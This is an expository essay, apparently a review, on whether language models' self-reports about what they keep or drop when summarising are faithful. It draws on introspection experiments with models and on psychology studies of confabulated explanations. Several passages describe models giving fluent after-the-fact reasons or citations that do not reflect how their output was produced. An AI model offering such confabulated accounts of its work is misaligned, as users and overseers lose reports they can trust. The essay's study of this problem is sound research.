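# Verbal self-reports as evidence of how language models select and compress information

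## What a report about selection claims, and what it could be based on

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text before it. People often use language models to summarise, and a summary leaves out most of its source. A reader who has only the summary cannot see what was left out, so they naturally ask the model. The model will produce a fluent reply stating that it kept the main findings, cut the background and tightened the wording. This reply is a self-report, which is a statement by a person or a model about how it produced its own output. People give much the same answers about their own summaries.

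Experiments are needed to determine whether such answers describe what happened. Testing "I put results first" requires different evidence from testing "I dropped that sentence because it was redundant." The information available to the model when it answered also matters, and this depends on when and where someone asked.

### Selection and condensation

The computer scientist Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, defined a summary by its "content reduction by selection and/or generalisation on what is important in the source". Selection determines which pieces of the source are kept. Generalisation is one form of condensation, which covers everything done to the kept pieces: shortening, merging, generalising and rewording. An invented source text of five facts illustrates selection and condensation.

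> (A) A hospital tested a twelve-week walking programme on 180 adults with high blood pressure. (B) Blood pressure fell 8 points more among the walkers than among adults who got only a leaflet. (C) Eleven walkers dropped out with knee pain. (D) The city council paid for the trial. (E) The walkers met on Tuesday and Friday mornings.

A model might summarise this as "In a trial of 180 adults, walking lowered blood pressure more than a leaflet did, though some walkers dropped out injured." Here the model has selected A, B and C and dropped D and E. It has condensed what it kept by merging A and B into one clause and changing "eleven walkers" with "knee pain" to "some walkers" who were "injured".

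Whether an omission counts as selection or condensation depends on how finely one divides the source. If the units are whole sentences, losing "8 points" is condensation of B, and a model that reports "I kept the result" is right. If the units are single claims, as in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), "8 points" is a separate unit that was dropped by selection, and the same report is only half right.

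Which facts are important also depends on what the summary is for. Sparck Jones held that a summary's purpose (the situation, the audience, the use) is the most important part of its context, and she regarded the all-purpose summary as an illusion. Fact D might matter most to the hospital's accountant, and fact E to somebody who wants to join the walks. So if a researcher asks a model which facts matter most, without naming a purpose, and then asks for a summary for doctors, the two answers can differ without either being wrong.

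The text-extraction programs of the 1990s that Sparck Jones surveyed selected whole sentences by word statistics, position in the text and cue words. A developer could look up a sentence's score to see why the program had kept it, so nobody needed a self-report. A language model provides no such scores, which is a large part of why its own account is a tempting substitute.

### Kinds of report

Self-reports about selection come in several forms, and each needs something different to be true.

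| Kind of report | Example for the walking text | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Importance rating | "Knee pain: 4 out of 5. Funder: 2 out of 5." | The model gives knee pain priority over the funder when it summarises |
| Concurrent report | "I'll lead with the result and skip the funding." | This plan guides the summary as the model writes it |
| Retrospective reason | "I left out the council because funding doesn't change the result." | Irrelevance to the result caused the omission |
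| Citation | A mark that ties "dropped out injured" to sentence C | The model took the clause from sentence C |
| Statement of policy | "I put results first." | Over many texts, the model leads with results because they are results |

When a model is asked how important a piece of information is, its rating does not describe any summary. The rating is evidence about selection only if this stated importance matches the observed importance, which can be inferred from what the model reliably keeps in its summaries, especially short ones.

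A concurrent report can become true because the model wrote it. Once the model has written "skip the funding", those words are part of the text from which it works out the next token, and they may lead it to leave the funding out of a summary that would otherwise have included it. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) covers both explaining before answering and answering before explaining, for simpler tasks. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives as a reason for doubt that asking a model to explain a decision may alter the decision. A plan that steers the summary seems to be a good account of that summary, but possibly a poor guide to what the model does when nobody asks it for a plan.

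A retrospective reason contains two claims. The first is that the summary omits the council, which anyone with both texts can check. The second is that it omits the council because funding does not change the result. This is a causal claim, and rereading the summary cannot settle it, because it implies something about a text that the model never saw. If the council's money had affected the result (say, because the council chose the walkers), the model would have been more likely to keep the sentence.

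A citation can also mean two things: that the source supports the clause, or that the model used the source to write it. Sentence C supports the clause about injured walkers whether or not the model used it. The model could have written the clause from a general expectation that some people get hurt in exercise trials, then added the citation afterwards. This post-hoc citation would correctly point the reader to supporting evidence but give the wrong account of how the clause was written.

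Statements of policy claim more than the others, because they cover summaries the model has not written yet. No single summary can establish "I put results first". The walking text would be an especially bad test, because its result is already near the top, so a model that merely followed the order of the source would write the same summary. If sentence B were moved to the end, the two policies would produce different summaries. A single summary can also depart from a policy the model usually follows. A model that nearly always names the funder may drop it here because the user wanted one sentence, so "I usually name the funder" and "I left the funder out for lack of room" can both be true. An answer such as "I focused on the key findings" could describe a general policy or only this summary, and the person who asked usually cannot tell which.

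### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. They were writing about explanations of all kinds, including heat maps that colour the input words by their supposed weight in the decision, but the distinction applies readily to self-reports.

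Suppose a model summarizing a study drops everything after the third sentence, and the fourth sentence names the council that funded the study. If the model says it left out the council because funding doesn't change the result, its explanation is plausible but unfaithful. It would be faithful to say that the council was left out because it came fourth, but most readers would think that a worse answer.

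Jacovi and Goldberg argued that asking people to judge the quality of explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone able to recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with that system, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlighted words would have nothing to do with how the model decided. Faithfulness is a relation between the report and the model, so it does not depend on the reader as plausibility does. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a layperson may accept a medical explanation in which a doctor would spot a flaw.

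Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation only approximates a process, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input on which the explanation and the process differ. They preferred to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. By that standard, a model's reports about its summaries might deserve some trust for clinical abstracts and very little for meeting transcripts. A report can also be partly faithful if it names part of the cause. For example, "You asked for one sentence" may explain why the model had to leave something out, but not why it left out the council.

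### What a model can draw on when it reports

When a model reads the walking text, each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes numbers for it called activations. The model uses these to compute a "key" and a "value" for each token at each layer, and stores them in a cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Later tokens draw on the cache through attention, which scores the earlier tokens for relevance and adds up their values in proportion to the scores. *Cartridges* (2025) describes the cache as effectively a representation of the document once a model has read a long one.

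If someone asks "why did you leave out the council?" straight after the summary, the model can draw on the visible text (source, request and summary) and on the cached products of its activations from reading the source and writing the summary. It can also draw on what it learned in training about how people explain their summaries. That knowledge alone is enough for a confabulation, a sincere-sounding account built from what seems likely, without access to the actual cause.

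A fresh instance, meaning the same model started on an empty conversation, has neither the text nor the activations. If the user pastes in the source and the summary, it has the text and computes its own activations. These can be close to the original ones, because a model's activations depend on its weights and the tokens it is given. Replaying an identical transcript from the beginning yields the same activations apart from small numerical differences, so in that sense the original instance has no memory of the occasion beyond the transcript. However, a summary quoted in a user's message makes a different transcript from one the model wrote in its own turn, so the activations will differ.

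The problem is worse in long conversations. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a page of developer documentation for its Claude models, describes a feature that has the model summarise the conversation once it passes a set size (150,000 tokens by default). The system then drops every message before the summary. In the default instructions, Anthropic tells the model that the raw history "may not be accessible and will be replaced with this summary". UK AISI's *Compaction*, a manual page for the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a similar arrangement that keeps the system and input messages and replaces only the conversation history. The model should then still be able to consult a document the user supplied at the start, but not one it fetched halfway through.

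If the model had only its one-sentence summary of the walking text left, it could not name the council or the meeting days. If asked what it had left out, it could only guess from what such texts usually contain. If asked why it had left out the council, it would no doubt give a reason, even though it knew of the council only from the question.

### The argument from the missing record

*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a model cannot really explain its own output, and the argument applies even when nothing has dropped out of the context. When a user asks for an explanation, producing it is "simply another execution of the language model", a further run of next-token predictions that produces text resembling a justification. An account of the mechanism would have to refer to the training data, parameters or activations that went into the output.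 The explanation cannot reflect this information if the model has no access to it while writing. Sarkar argues that requesting the answer and explanation in a single prompt does not change this, even though each may then influence the other. He proposes the word "exoplanation" for such texts because they stand outside the output they appear to explain.

Sarkar's argument depends on its "if". Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the argument but leave out the "if", stating as fact that models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. They then draw a milder conclusion than his, that genuine introspection is unlikely. But the lack of access does not follow from the fact that a self-report is produced by a further execution of the model. Access depends on what that execution can reach. Copying out sentence D also takes a further execution, and a model can do it perfectly well because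 sentence D is in its context.

Part of the record is gone. *Expected Attention* (2025), a paper on shrinking the cache, notes that modern implementations compute attention scores on the fly without building the full table, so even the scores for past tokens are unavailable. The weights the model gave to the words of sentence C while writing "some walkers dropped out injured" no longer exist by the time anyone asks about them. The cache does preserve the keys and values for the source and the summary. These are a form of the activations, which are on Sarkar's list of what a true explanation would draw on. The lost attention scores helped to shape the summary's keys and values, because the output of attention at one layer feeds into the next, so the cache holds a trace of the process, though much less than a log.

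Whether a model uses the trace is a separate question. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) describes how a model could judge whether it meant to write a certain word. It might ignore its earlier intention and work out afresh, from the raw text, what it would have written, or it might consult the representation of that intention which it computed at the time. There are also intermediate possibilities, since a model can attend to anything from the raw input to the states of its late layers. In the case of the missing council, the model might reread sentence D and judge it dispensable, or it might draw on whatever state led it to omit D while it was writing. Working the answer out afresh will often give the right result, because the same weights process the same text. It will go wrong when the original omission depended on something that the new judgement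 does not repeat, such as D's place late in the source.

There is some evidence that models consult earlier states. In three studies, researchers altered activations or cache entries from before the question. Lindsey used this method to get Claude models to say they had intended a word that he had forced on them. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, used it to reverse a model's verdict on whether someone else had begun its answer. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a model could detect a concept planted this way in an earlier turn. None of these experiments concerned summaries, and Lindsey describes failures of introspection as the norm.

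That makes Sarkar's "cannot" too strong. A weaker version of his suspicion still holds, because a model need not use the trace when a good-sounding reason is easier to produce. Jacovi and Goldberg had made the related point that training a system on human-written explanations mostly makes its own explanations plausible and doesn't guarantee that they are faithful.

### Agreement between ratings and summaries

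Researchers commonly compare stated with observed importance using Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, which measures how well two orderings of the same items agree. Suppose a researcher asks a model for shorter and shorter summaries of the walking text. Fact E disappears first, then D, C and B, and only A remains at the end, so the observed ranking is A, B, C, D, E. The researcher then asks the model to rank the facts by importance, and it gives the ranking A, C, B, E, D.

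| Fact | Rank by survival | Rank by rating | Difference *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. For *n* items without ties the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

which here gives 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and a value near 0 means that neither order helps to predict the other. (Ties, which a five-point rating scale produces all the time, need a slightly longer calculation on averaged ranks.)

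A model can score 0.8 by luck when it ranks only five items. Of the 120 possible orders, 8 score 0.8 or more against any given one, so a model that ranked the facts at random would do at least this well about one time in fifteen. Longer lists make such a high score less likely by chance.

They do not address the deeper problem, which is that a ranking can be right without any access to the process that made the selection. The five facts appear in the source in the same order in which they survive. Someone who had never used the model could rank earlier sentences above later ones, score a perfect 1, and beat the model's own report. A reader who knows that trial write-ups emphasize results over meeting days would probably do well too. And if the model can see the summary while it rates the facts, it can simply rate the facts that appear there highly.

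Under Lindsey's criteria for introspection, a model's description of an internal state must be accurate. It must also depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different description, and this dependence must not run through the model's visible output. Spearman's ρ is evidence only of accuracy. To test for introspection, a researcher would at least need to know how well an outsider, such as another model, scores when given the same text. Only a higher score than the outsider's would hint at privileged access, meaning knowledge of one's own processing that such an outsider lacks. Even then, the model could have worked out its answer afresh, since a model that judges the text again with the same weights that wrote the summary will tend to agree with itself.

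A low ρ is also hard to interpret, because the model's ratings may vary between runs, or it may have rated the facts for one purpose and summarised them for another. ρ also measures only agreement in rank order, so a model could rank all five facts correctly and still give a false account of why "eleven" became "some".

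## What psychology found about people's reports on their own judgements

Long before language models, psychologists had to deal with self-reports that were correct but not based on knowledge of how the judgement was made. For decades they had asked people why they bought a detergent, took a job or got divorced, and people had answered readily. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause a choice of that kind, rather than by looking back at how they made it. They make this judgement using theories they share with most people around them, and report the likeliest cause. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may simply have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that the people he most disliked were absent.

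When people explain a judgement by naming a plausible cause, they will often be right, because the plausible cause is often the real one. On this account, they should go wrong when the real cause is something nobody would think of, or when an obvious candidate has no effect.

### Causes that people overlooked

To test this, the experimenters had to know the real cause, so they changed one thing for some participants and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. In one experiment, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs. Some learned "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to say "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the target word came up 20% of the time instead of 10%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers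 used it. When the experimenters asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had some effect, but these reports had little to do with how much the pairs had influenced the answers. For some target words nobody reported an influence, and for others many more people reported one than the pairs had probably affected.

In a better-known experiment, 52 shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was of the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet no one mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some shoppers may have denied it to avoid looking foolish. But they also expected people to be especially blind to the effects of position and order, because it seems outrageous that either could affect a judgement of quality.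 A summariser who drops a sentence because it comes late in the source would be just as unlikely to recognise that as the reason.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical re-reading of the stocking study, argues that introspection is supposed to observe the process of deciding, not the psychological causes of that process, and that sceptics have misjudged this. A shopper who says she compared the knit and judged the last pair finest might then be describing her deliberation correctly, even though the pair's position swayed it. But if she says she chose the pair *because* it had the better knit, she is making a claim about the cause, and a false one, since the pairs did not differ in knit.

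Nisbett and Wilson also drew on older experiments, and their reading of these is more open to dispute. In 1970 Storms and Nisbett gave people with insomnia a placebo pill, telling some that it would cause alertness and a rapid heartbeat and others that it would relax them. Attribution theory holds that people's feelings and behaviour depend on what they take to be the causes of their own reactions, so Storms and Nisbett predicted that the first group would blame the pill for their wakefulness, worry less about their lives and fall asleep sooner. That group did report falling asleep 28% faster, while the second reported taking 42% longer. When asked why, participants mentioned an exam that was now over or trouble with a girlfriend that was clearing up. They insisted that they had forgotten about the pill as soon as they had taken it.

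Nisbett and Wilson considered this a mental process that people could not report. In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller suspected that the argument served to protect attribution theory from an awkward finding. Participants' behaviour had shown the effects that the theory predicted, but their own accounts had entirely failed to support it. The obvious conclusion is that the reasoning never took place, unless people cannot report such reasoning. Smith and Miller also complained that nothing could refute the thesis as Nisbett and Wilson had stated it.

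Nisbett and Wilson had a partial answer. What the experimenters said about the pill had affected the results, whatever went on in the participants' minds, and no participant mentioned it. This supports the claim that people overlook real influences, but it doesn't show how the influence worked. Experiments on summaries have the same limit. A researcher can change the source and find an influence that a self-report leaves out, but still not know how the summariser arrived at the summary.

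### Passages that changed nothing

The experiment closest to summarising used an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken woman whose husband has just left her accidentally lets her baby drown while washing it. Nisbett and Wilson prepared four versions: the complete excerpt, one without a passage about the baby's messy crib, one without a physical description of the baby, and one without either passage. Each of 152 students read one version and rated its emotional impact. Nisbett and Wilson then showed the students both passages and asked how each had affected the impact or, if it was missing from their version, how it would have affected it.

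This gave them two measures of each passage's effect. Comparing the average ratings of students who had read a passage with those of students who had not showed its real effect, without requiring introspection. For each passage, the two averages differed by less than 0.10 on a seven-point scale. The students' own accounts were quite different. Of those who had read about the crib, 86% said the passage had increased the impact. Two thirds of those who had read the description of the baby said it had made a difference, and in this group two and a half times as many students thought it had increased the impact as thought it had reduced it.

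If the crib passage had really raised the ratings of 86% of its readers by only half a point and left the rest unchanged, the average would have risen by 0.43 points, more than four times the largest difference the experimenters found. But Nisbett and Wilson don't report the averages or the spread around them. If most students had already rated the drowning near the top of the scale, no extra passage could have raised their ratings much. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that students may have sensed that the experimenters expected the passages to matter. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, raised this kind of objection to Nisbett and Wilson's data in general.

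Students who had not read a passage as part of a story predicted almost exactly the effects reported by students who had. Reading it in the story seems to have added nothing to the reports. Both groups could have been relying on the same common-sense theory that graphic detail makes a sad scene sadder.

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) objected that nobody could have answered the question from memory. A student who has read only one version of a story has no memory of reacting to another version, so she cannot recall a difference. This is a fair criticism of the study as a test of memory, but the students still answered, and in doing so made claims about a version they had not read. A summariser who gives a reason for leaving out the council also makes a claim about a version of the source that she never read.

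### What outsiders guessed

Nisbett and Wilson gave most weight to an experiment that Nisbett had run with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her a superb academic record, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or said she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader then judged the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had influenced each judgement. The researchers measured the real influence of the coffee, for example, by taking the average judgement of readers whose file mentioned it and subtracting the average judgement of readers whose file did not.

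Another group of women, the observers, never saw a file. They answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was physically attractive. The table gives correlations, on the same scale as Spearman's ρ.

| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real influences |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| How much the reader liked her | .89 | −.31 |
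| Sympathy for clients | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

Readers reported very accurately what had affected their judgement of intelligence, but the observers did slightly better, with a correlation of .98. It is common knowledge that a good academic record suggests intelligence. On the other three judgements, the readers' reports were close to worthless, and the observers' guesses were about as bad. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had used the same theories. They proposed counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the situation. Researchers have since applied the same test to language models.

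Critics pointed out that two people can agree because both are right. A reader may really have noticed that the academic record raised her opinion of the applicant's intelligence, while an observer guessed that it would. With the observers at .98, the readers had almost no room to do better, so their failure to do so doesn't show how they knew. Adair and Spinner likewise held that similarity between participants and observers confounds the test. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) quotes at length the psychologist Peter White, who thought the whole approach had reached a dead end because nobody can assume a simple relationship between access and accuracy.

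The objection is much weaker for the other three judgements, where readers and observers were wrong in much the same way. If a reader could observe the causes of her own liking, her reports on those judgements should have departed from the common theory. However, each correlation seems to rest on only five factors, too few for a precise estimate. The researchers also averaged over readers before correlating. If the spilled coffee made one woman like the applicant more and another like her less, and both knew it, the averages would hide their knowledge.

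Nisbett and Wilson held that even if participants explained their own behaviour more accurately than observers did, this would not prove that the participants had observed its causes. They accepted that people have private knowledge that outsiders lack, such as what they were paying attention to, what they intended, or that they have always loathed being slapped on the back by strangers. People could use this knowledge to make a better guess about the causes of their behaviour without observing them.

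### Reports of what held attention

Ericsson and Simon built their account of self-reports on this private knowledge, starting from the limits of short-term memory, which holds only the few items a person has most recently attended to. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head may briefly hold 315, the product of 7 and 45, in short-term memory and can report it. Someone adding 3 and 4 has no intermediate steps to report, because the answer comes straight from long-term memory. Practice has a similar effect on longer tasks, because a well-practised skill leaves no intermediate results in short-term memory.

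On this model, a person who thinks aloud puts into words what she is already attending to. This may slow her down a little but should not change how she does the task. If someone asks her to explain herself, she has to attend to things she would otherwise have ignored, and that can change what she does. If someone asks about something she never attended to, she can only infer an answer.

Ericsson and Simon collected evidence that people's reports of information they attended to can be very accurate. In one card-sorting experiment, participants stated a rule on each trial and then placed the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another study, participants described afterwards how they had been responding, and their descriptions fitted more than 90% of the sequences. People could do these simple tasks by holding a rule in mind, but deciding that a sentence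 is dispensable may not work that way.

The model predicts that when someone summarises the walking text aloud, "I am looking at the results paragraph" is a fairly safe report, because it names what she is attending to as she speaks. "I dropped the meeting days because they were redundant" is riskier. If she thought "redundant" when she reached that sentence, she can report the thought soon afterwards, but she still has to infer that it made her drop the meeting days. If she passed over the sentence without thinking anything, she has nothing to remember. Ericsson and Simon quote an earlier psychologist, Karl Duncker, who held that a record of someone thinking aloud is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". This is a serious limitation in a study of summaries, because much of summarising is leaving things out.

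The wording of the question also matters. Ericsson and Simon considered a yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" weak evidence, because a person could say yes without remembering anything. Mentioning X unprompted is stronger evidence. The question "Did you drop it because it was redundant?" has the same fault as the first, because it supplies the reason the questioner is trying to find out.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know what they are attending to and can often report the intermediate results of their thinking, and Ericsson and Simon observed that this is exactly what their own model places in short-term memory. They did disagree about timing. Nisbett and Wilson said that in almost all the studies, researchers questioned participants immediately, often within seconds. Ericsson and Simon thought that in most of them the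 delay was long enough for the relevant information to have left short-term memory. They also conceded that they could only speculate about what the participants had attended to, because nobody had recorded it.

Wilson continued to hold that people cannot access much of their own minds through introspection. In a later review, *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn (2004) described experiments in which people judged the slope of a hill. People tend to overestimate slopes when they describe them in words, and joggers gave higher estimates after a long run. But the run did not affect their ability to tilt a board to match the hill. What people say about a slope can therefore differ from the estimate that guides their movements. Similarly, the importance people assign to a sentence when asked might differ from the importance they give it when summarising.

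### Stated weights and recovered weights

Psychologists can check this kind of mismatch by collecting many judgements from one person and calculating which features of the cases best account for them. Suppose an editor scores sentences from 0 to 10 for how much they deserve a place in a summary. She says that 80% of her score depends on whether the sentence states a result and 20% on whether it comes early in the text. She gives these scores:

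| Sentence | States a result | Comes early | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 9 |
| 2 | yes | no | 5 |
| 3 | no | yes | 8 |
| 4 | no | no | 2 |

Regression finds the weights that bring a formula's predictions as close as possible to the actual scores, by making the sum of the squared errors as small as it can be. With "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, it gives

score = 2.5 + 2 × (states a result) + 5 × (comes early).

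The four sentences cover every combination once, so the weights are easy to check by hand. The early sentences average 8.5 and the late ones 3.5, a difference of 5. The sentences with results average 7 and the others 5, a difference of 2. The formula predicts 9.5, 4.5, 7.5 and 2.5, so it is off by half a point each time. Position therefore accounts for 5/7 of the total weight, or about 71%, and results for about 29%, which is nearly the reverse of the policy the editor described.

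A real study would need far more than four judgements, and the features would have to vary independently. If results always came early, regression could not separate the effects of the two features. The weights also show only that the editor's scores behave *as if* she added up the features, which she may never do.

Nisbett and Wilson discuss Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein's 1971 review of such studies. Most participants were clinical psychologists making diagnoses from personality test scores, or stockbrokers assessing shares from figures such as the earnings ratio. Slovic and Lichtenstein found serious discrepancies between stated and recovered weights in every study that allowed the comparison, and concluded that people had poor insight into their own judgements.

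Nisbett and Wilson accepted this, but they were struck that nearly all the studies showed at least some agreement between the two sets of weights. Apart from some experiments on learning, this was almost the only evidence of accurate self-report they could find. They attributed it to professional training. Clinicians learn that a high score on the schizophrenia scale points to severe illness, so they could probably have stated their weights before seeing any cases. To test this explanation, Nisbett and Wilson suggested asking a stockbroker for his neighbour's weights as well as his own. If the weights he gave for his neighbour predicted his own judgements as well as the weights he gave for himself, his self-report would have added nothing. The studies in the review had no such control. By the same reasoning, a professional abstractor who says she puts results first might be repeating her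 training, and might also be right.

### Reasons for choosing the wrong face

Most of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments could show only that a group's reports were wrong on average. Johansson and colleagues used a method that can show when an individual's report is wrong. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the face they found more attractive in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to swap the chosen face for the rejected one, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

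In the original 2005 experiment, people noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. In a second one, in which 80 participants had four seconds to make each choice, they noticed 27.5%. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. One said its eyes "were very big and beautiful", and another said the woman reminded her of a good friend. The researchers call this choice blindness.

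Johansson and colleagues had expected explanations of swapped choices to be less emotional, less detailed and less certain than explanations of real ones. Independent raters who did not know which were which found no difference on any of the three. In the second experiment, the researchers compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 ordinary ones by counting kinds of words and by using latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that compares texts based on which words tend to appear in similar contexts. They found very few differences.

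An explanation that cites a feature found only in the rejected face cannot give the real reason for the choice. Some of the explanations may still have been partly true, since a person who likes big eyes could have seen them in both faces. The experiments also don't establish that people invent their explanations when nobody has swapped the cards. Someone who really chose a face for its eyes would say much the same thing as someone who made that reason up. But the experiments show that a listener cannot tell true explanations from false ones by how detailed or confident they sound. It is less clear how often people would accept a swap in their own writing. Participants had only a few seconds with each pair of strangers' faces, whereas someone who had spent an hour on a summary might well notice if an experimenter had replaced the second paragraph.

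## What people say about their summaries and what they keep

Researchers can see what a writer kept by comparing a summary with its source. Educational psychologists did this closely in the early 1980s, mostly to find out why some pupils summarise badly, and several also asked the writers what they were doing. Their studies can show whether what people say about summarising matches the summaries they write.

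### Five rules for shortening a text

Before researchers could describe what summarisers do, they needed a list of possible operations. Walter Kintsch and Teun van Dijk had proposed one in the late 1970s as part of a theory of how people understand texts. In their theory, rules called macrorules delete some of a text's propositions, or single claims, and replace groups of others with something more general to produce the gist. In *Macrorules for Summarizing Texts*, Brown and Day (1983) turned this theory into rules concrete enough to look for in a finished summary, and tested five of them.

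They rewrote two schoolbook passages of about 500 words, one about desert life and one about the harm done by noise, so that each rule could apply at three to five known places. Sixty-seven students took part, from fifth graders with an average age of ten to first-year university students. The students read each passage three times, summarised it at any length they liked, and then wrote a second summary of 60 words. They had the passage in front of them throughout. The table gives the share of suitable places where each group applied each rule in the 60-word summaries. The first example comes from the walking text and the others from the desert passage.

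| Rule | Example | 5th grade | 7th grade | 10th grade | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete trivia | Drop the walkers' meeting days | 95% | 93% | 91% | 95% |
| Delete repetition | Keep one of two sentences that both say desert animals are active at night because of the heat | 96% | 95% | 93% | 98% |
| Replace a list with its category | Write "flowers" for "daisies, poppies, marigolds and lilies" | 52% | 51% | 82% | 85% |
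| Select a topic sentence | Copy the sentence that states how desert plants survive | 28% | 33% | 52% | 53% |
| Invent a topic sentence | Write that annual plants wait as seeds for rain, where the paragraph describes this cycle but never states it | 14% | 23% | 38% | 46% |

The figures for lists leave out those that students dropped altogether, which the fifth graders did with more than half of them.

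Ten-year-olds were as good as university students at leaving things out, but much worse at applying the rules that require rewording or recognising which sentence states a paragraph's main point. Brown and Day attributed this to the copy-delete strategy: younger students decided on each piece of the passage in order and copied what they kept more or less word for word. This strategy doesn't help when a paragraph doesn't state its main point.

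This matters for self-reports because a ten-year-old and a university student could both truthfully say "I left out the unimportant parts" while working in quite different ways. More specific reports can be informative, and some of the children's were. Brown and Day mention interviews in which seventh and eighth graders often said they copied from their sources word for word when preparing papers. They were admitting to something their teachers were unlikely to have taught them, and summaries written by other children of about that age support their reports.

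Brown and Day inferred the rules from finished summaries, so their scores, like weights recovered by regression, show only that students wrote as if they were following the rules. A student who wrote "flowers" may have deliberately replaced the list, or may have remembered the passage as being about flowers. The scoring could also penalise skilled summarising. University students used 72% of the available topic sentences when they could write at any length, but 53% when limited to 60 words. Brown and Day thought the word limit had led students to begin merging paragraphs, and a student who covered two paragraphs with one sentence lost credit for a topic sentence.

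### Two experts thinking aloud

For a second experiment, Brown and Day contacted six graduate students in English who had taught first-year writing at least twice. They kept two who could talk while summarising and had done well on a summarising test. These two summarised one of the passages in silence. Two weeks later, Brown and Day asked them how they taught summarising and what the basic rules were, then had them summarise the other passage while thinking aloud.

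In the interview, the experts said that a summary should state the theme concisely, avoid repetition and include only the main ideas, which is the kind of advice writing textbooks had given for decades. Neither described a set of rules for writing one. Once they started work, 40% of their comments stated a rule, 45% were about the content of the passage and 14% were irrelevant. Of the comments that stated a rule, 68% explicitly stated one of the five rules, or about 27% of all comments. One expert pointed out that "annual plants" had replaced the names of the four flowers. The other main rule they mentioned was to combine paragraphs.

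The summaries matched these comments. The experts replaced a list with its category at every opportunity, compared with 70% of the time for the university students. They also invented 84% of the missing topic sentences, compared with 49% for the students, and the experts combined paragraphs whenever possible.

The experts' concurrent reports were more specific than their interview answers. Brown and Day took this contrast as support for Ericsson and Simon, who had argued that people report more accurately on what they are doing than on what they generally do. But the experiment doesn't show a difference in accuracy, because the interview answers weren't inaccurate. "Include only the main ideas" is a fair description of both experts' summaries, though it doesn't say how to find or express a main idea.

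The instructions may also have encouraged the experts to talk about rules. Brown and Day first asked them what the rules of a good summary were, then told them to comment on their own work as they went and to name any general rules they noticed themselves following. This goes beyond saying what comes to mind, and under Ericsson and Simon's model it could have led the experts to look for rules in work they normally did without any.

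Many of the experts' remarks also described changes that anybody could have found by comparing the passage with the draft, such as four flowers becoming "annual plants". The reasons they gave are more interesting. One expert left out the explanation that animals wait or sleep through the day because of the heat, saying that readers could work this out for themselves. None of the five rules covers such an omission, so this self-report pointed to something the researchers' scoring had missed. But the expert may have dropped the explanation first and only then noticed that readers could do without it.

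Brown and Day's experiment is weak evidence about summarisers in general because it had only two participants, chosen partly because they could talk while they worked. Someone whose skill has become automatic might summarise just as well but have nothing to report, and this selection method would have excluded that person.

### Ratings set against summaries

Winograd (1983), in *Strategic Difficulties in Summarizing Texts*, tested far more people and collected two kinds of self-report: ratings of importance and statements of policy. He used a standard reading test to divide 75 American eighth graders into 36 poor readers and 39 good readers, and he also tested 37 adults from the University of Illinois. The adults read eight articles of about 340 words each, and every child read six of them.

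After reading an article and answering questions about it, participants wrote a 60-word summary with the article at hand. They also rated every sentence from 1 to 5 for its importance to the whole article and picked the five most important. The children summarised their first three articles before judging importance and reversed the order for the other three. In written questions, Winograd asked everyone what it means to summarise an article and had them list at least three ways they decided what to include.

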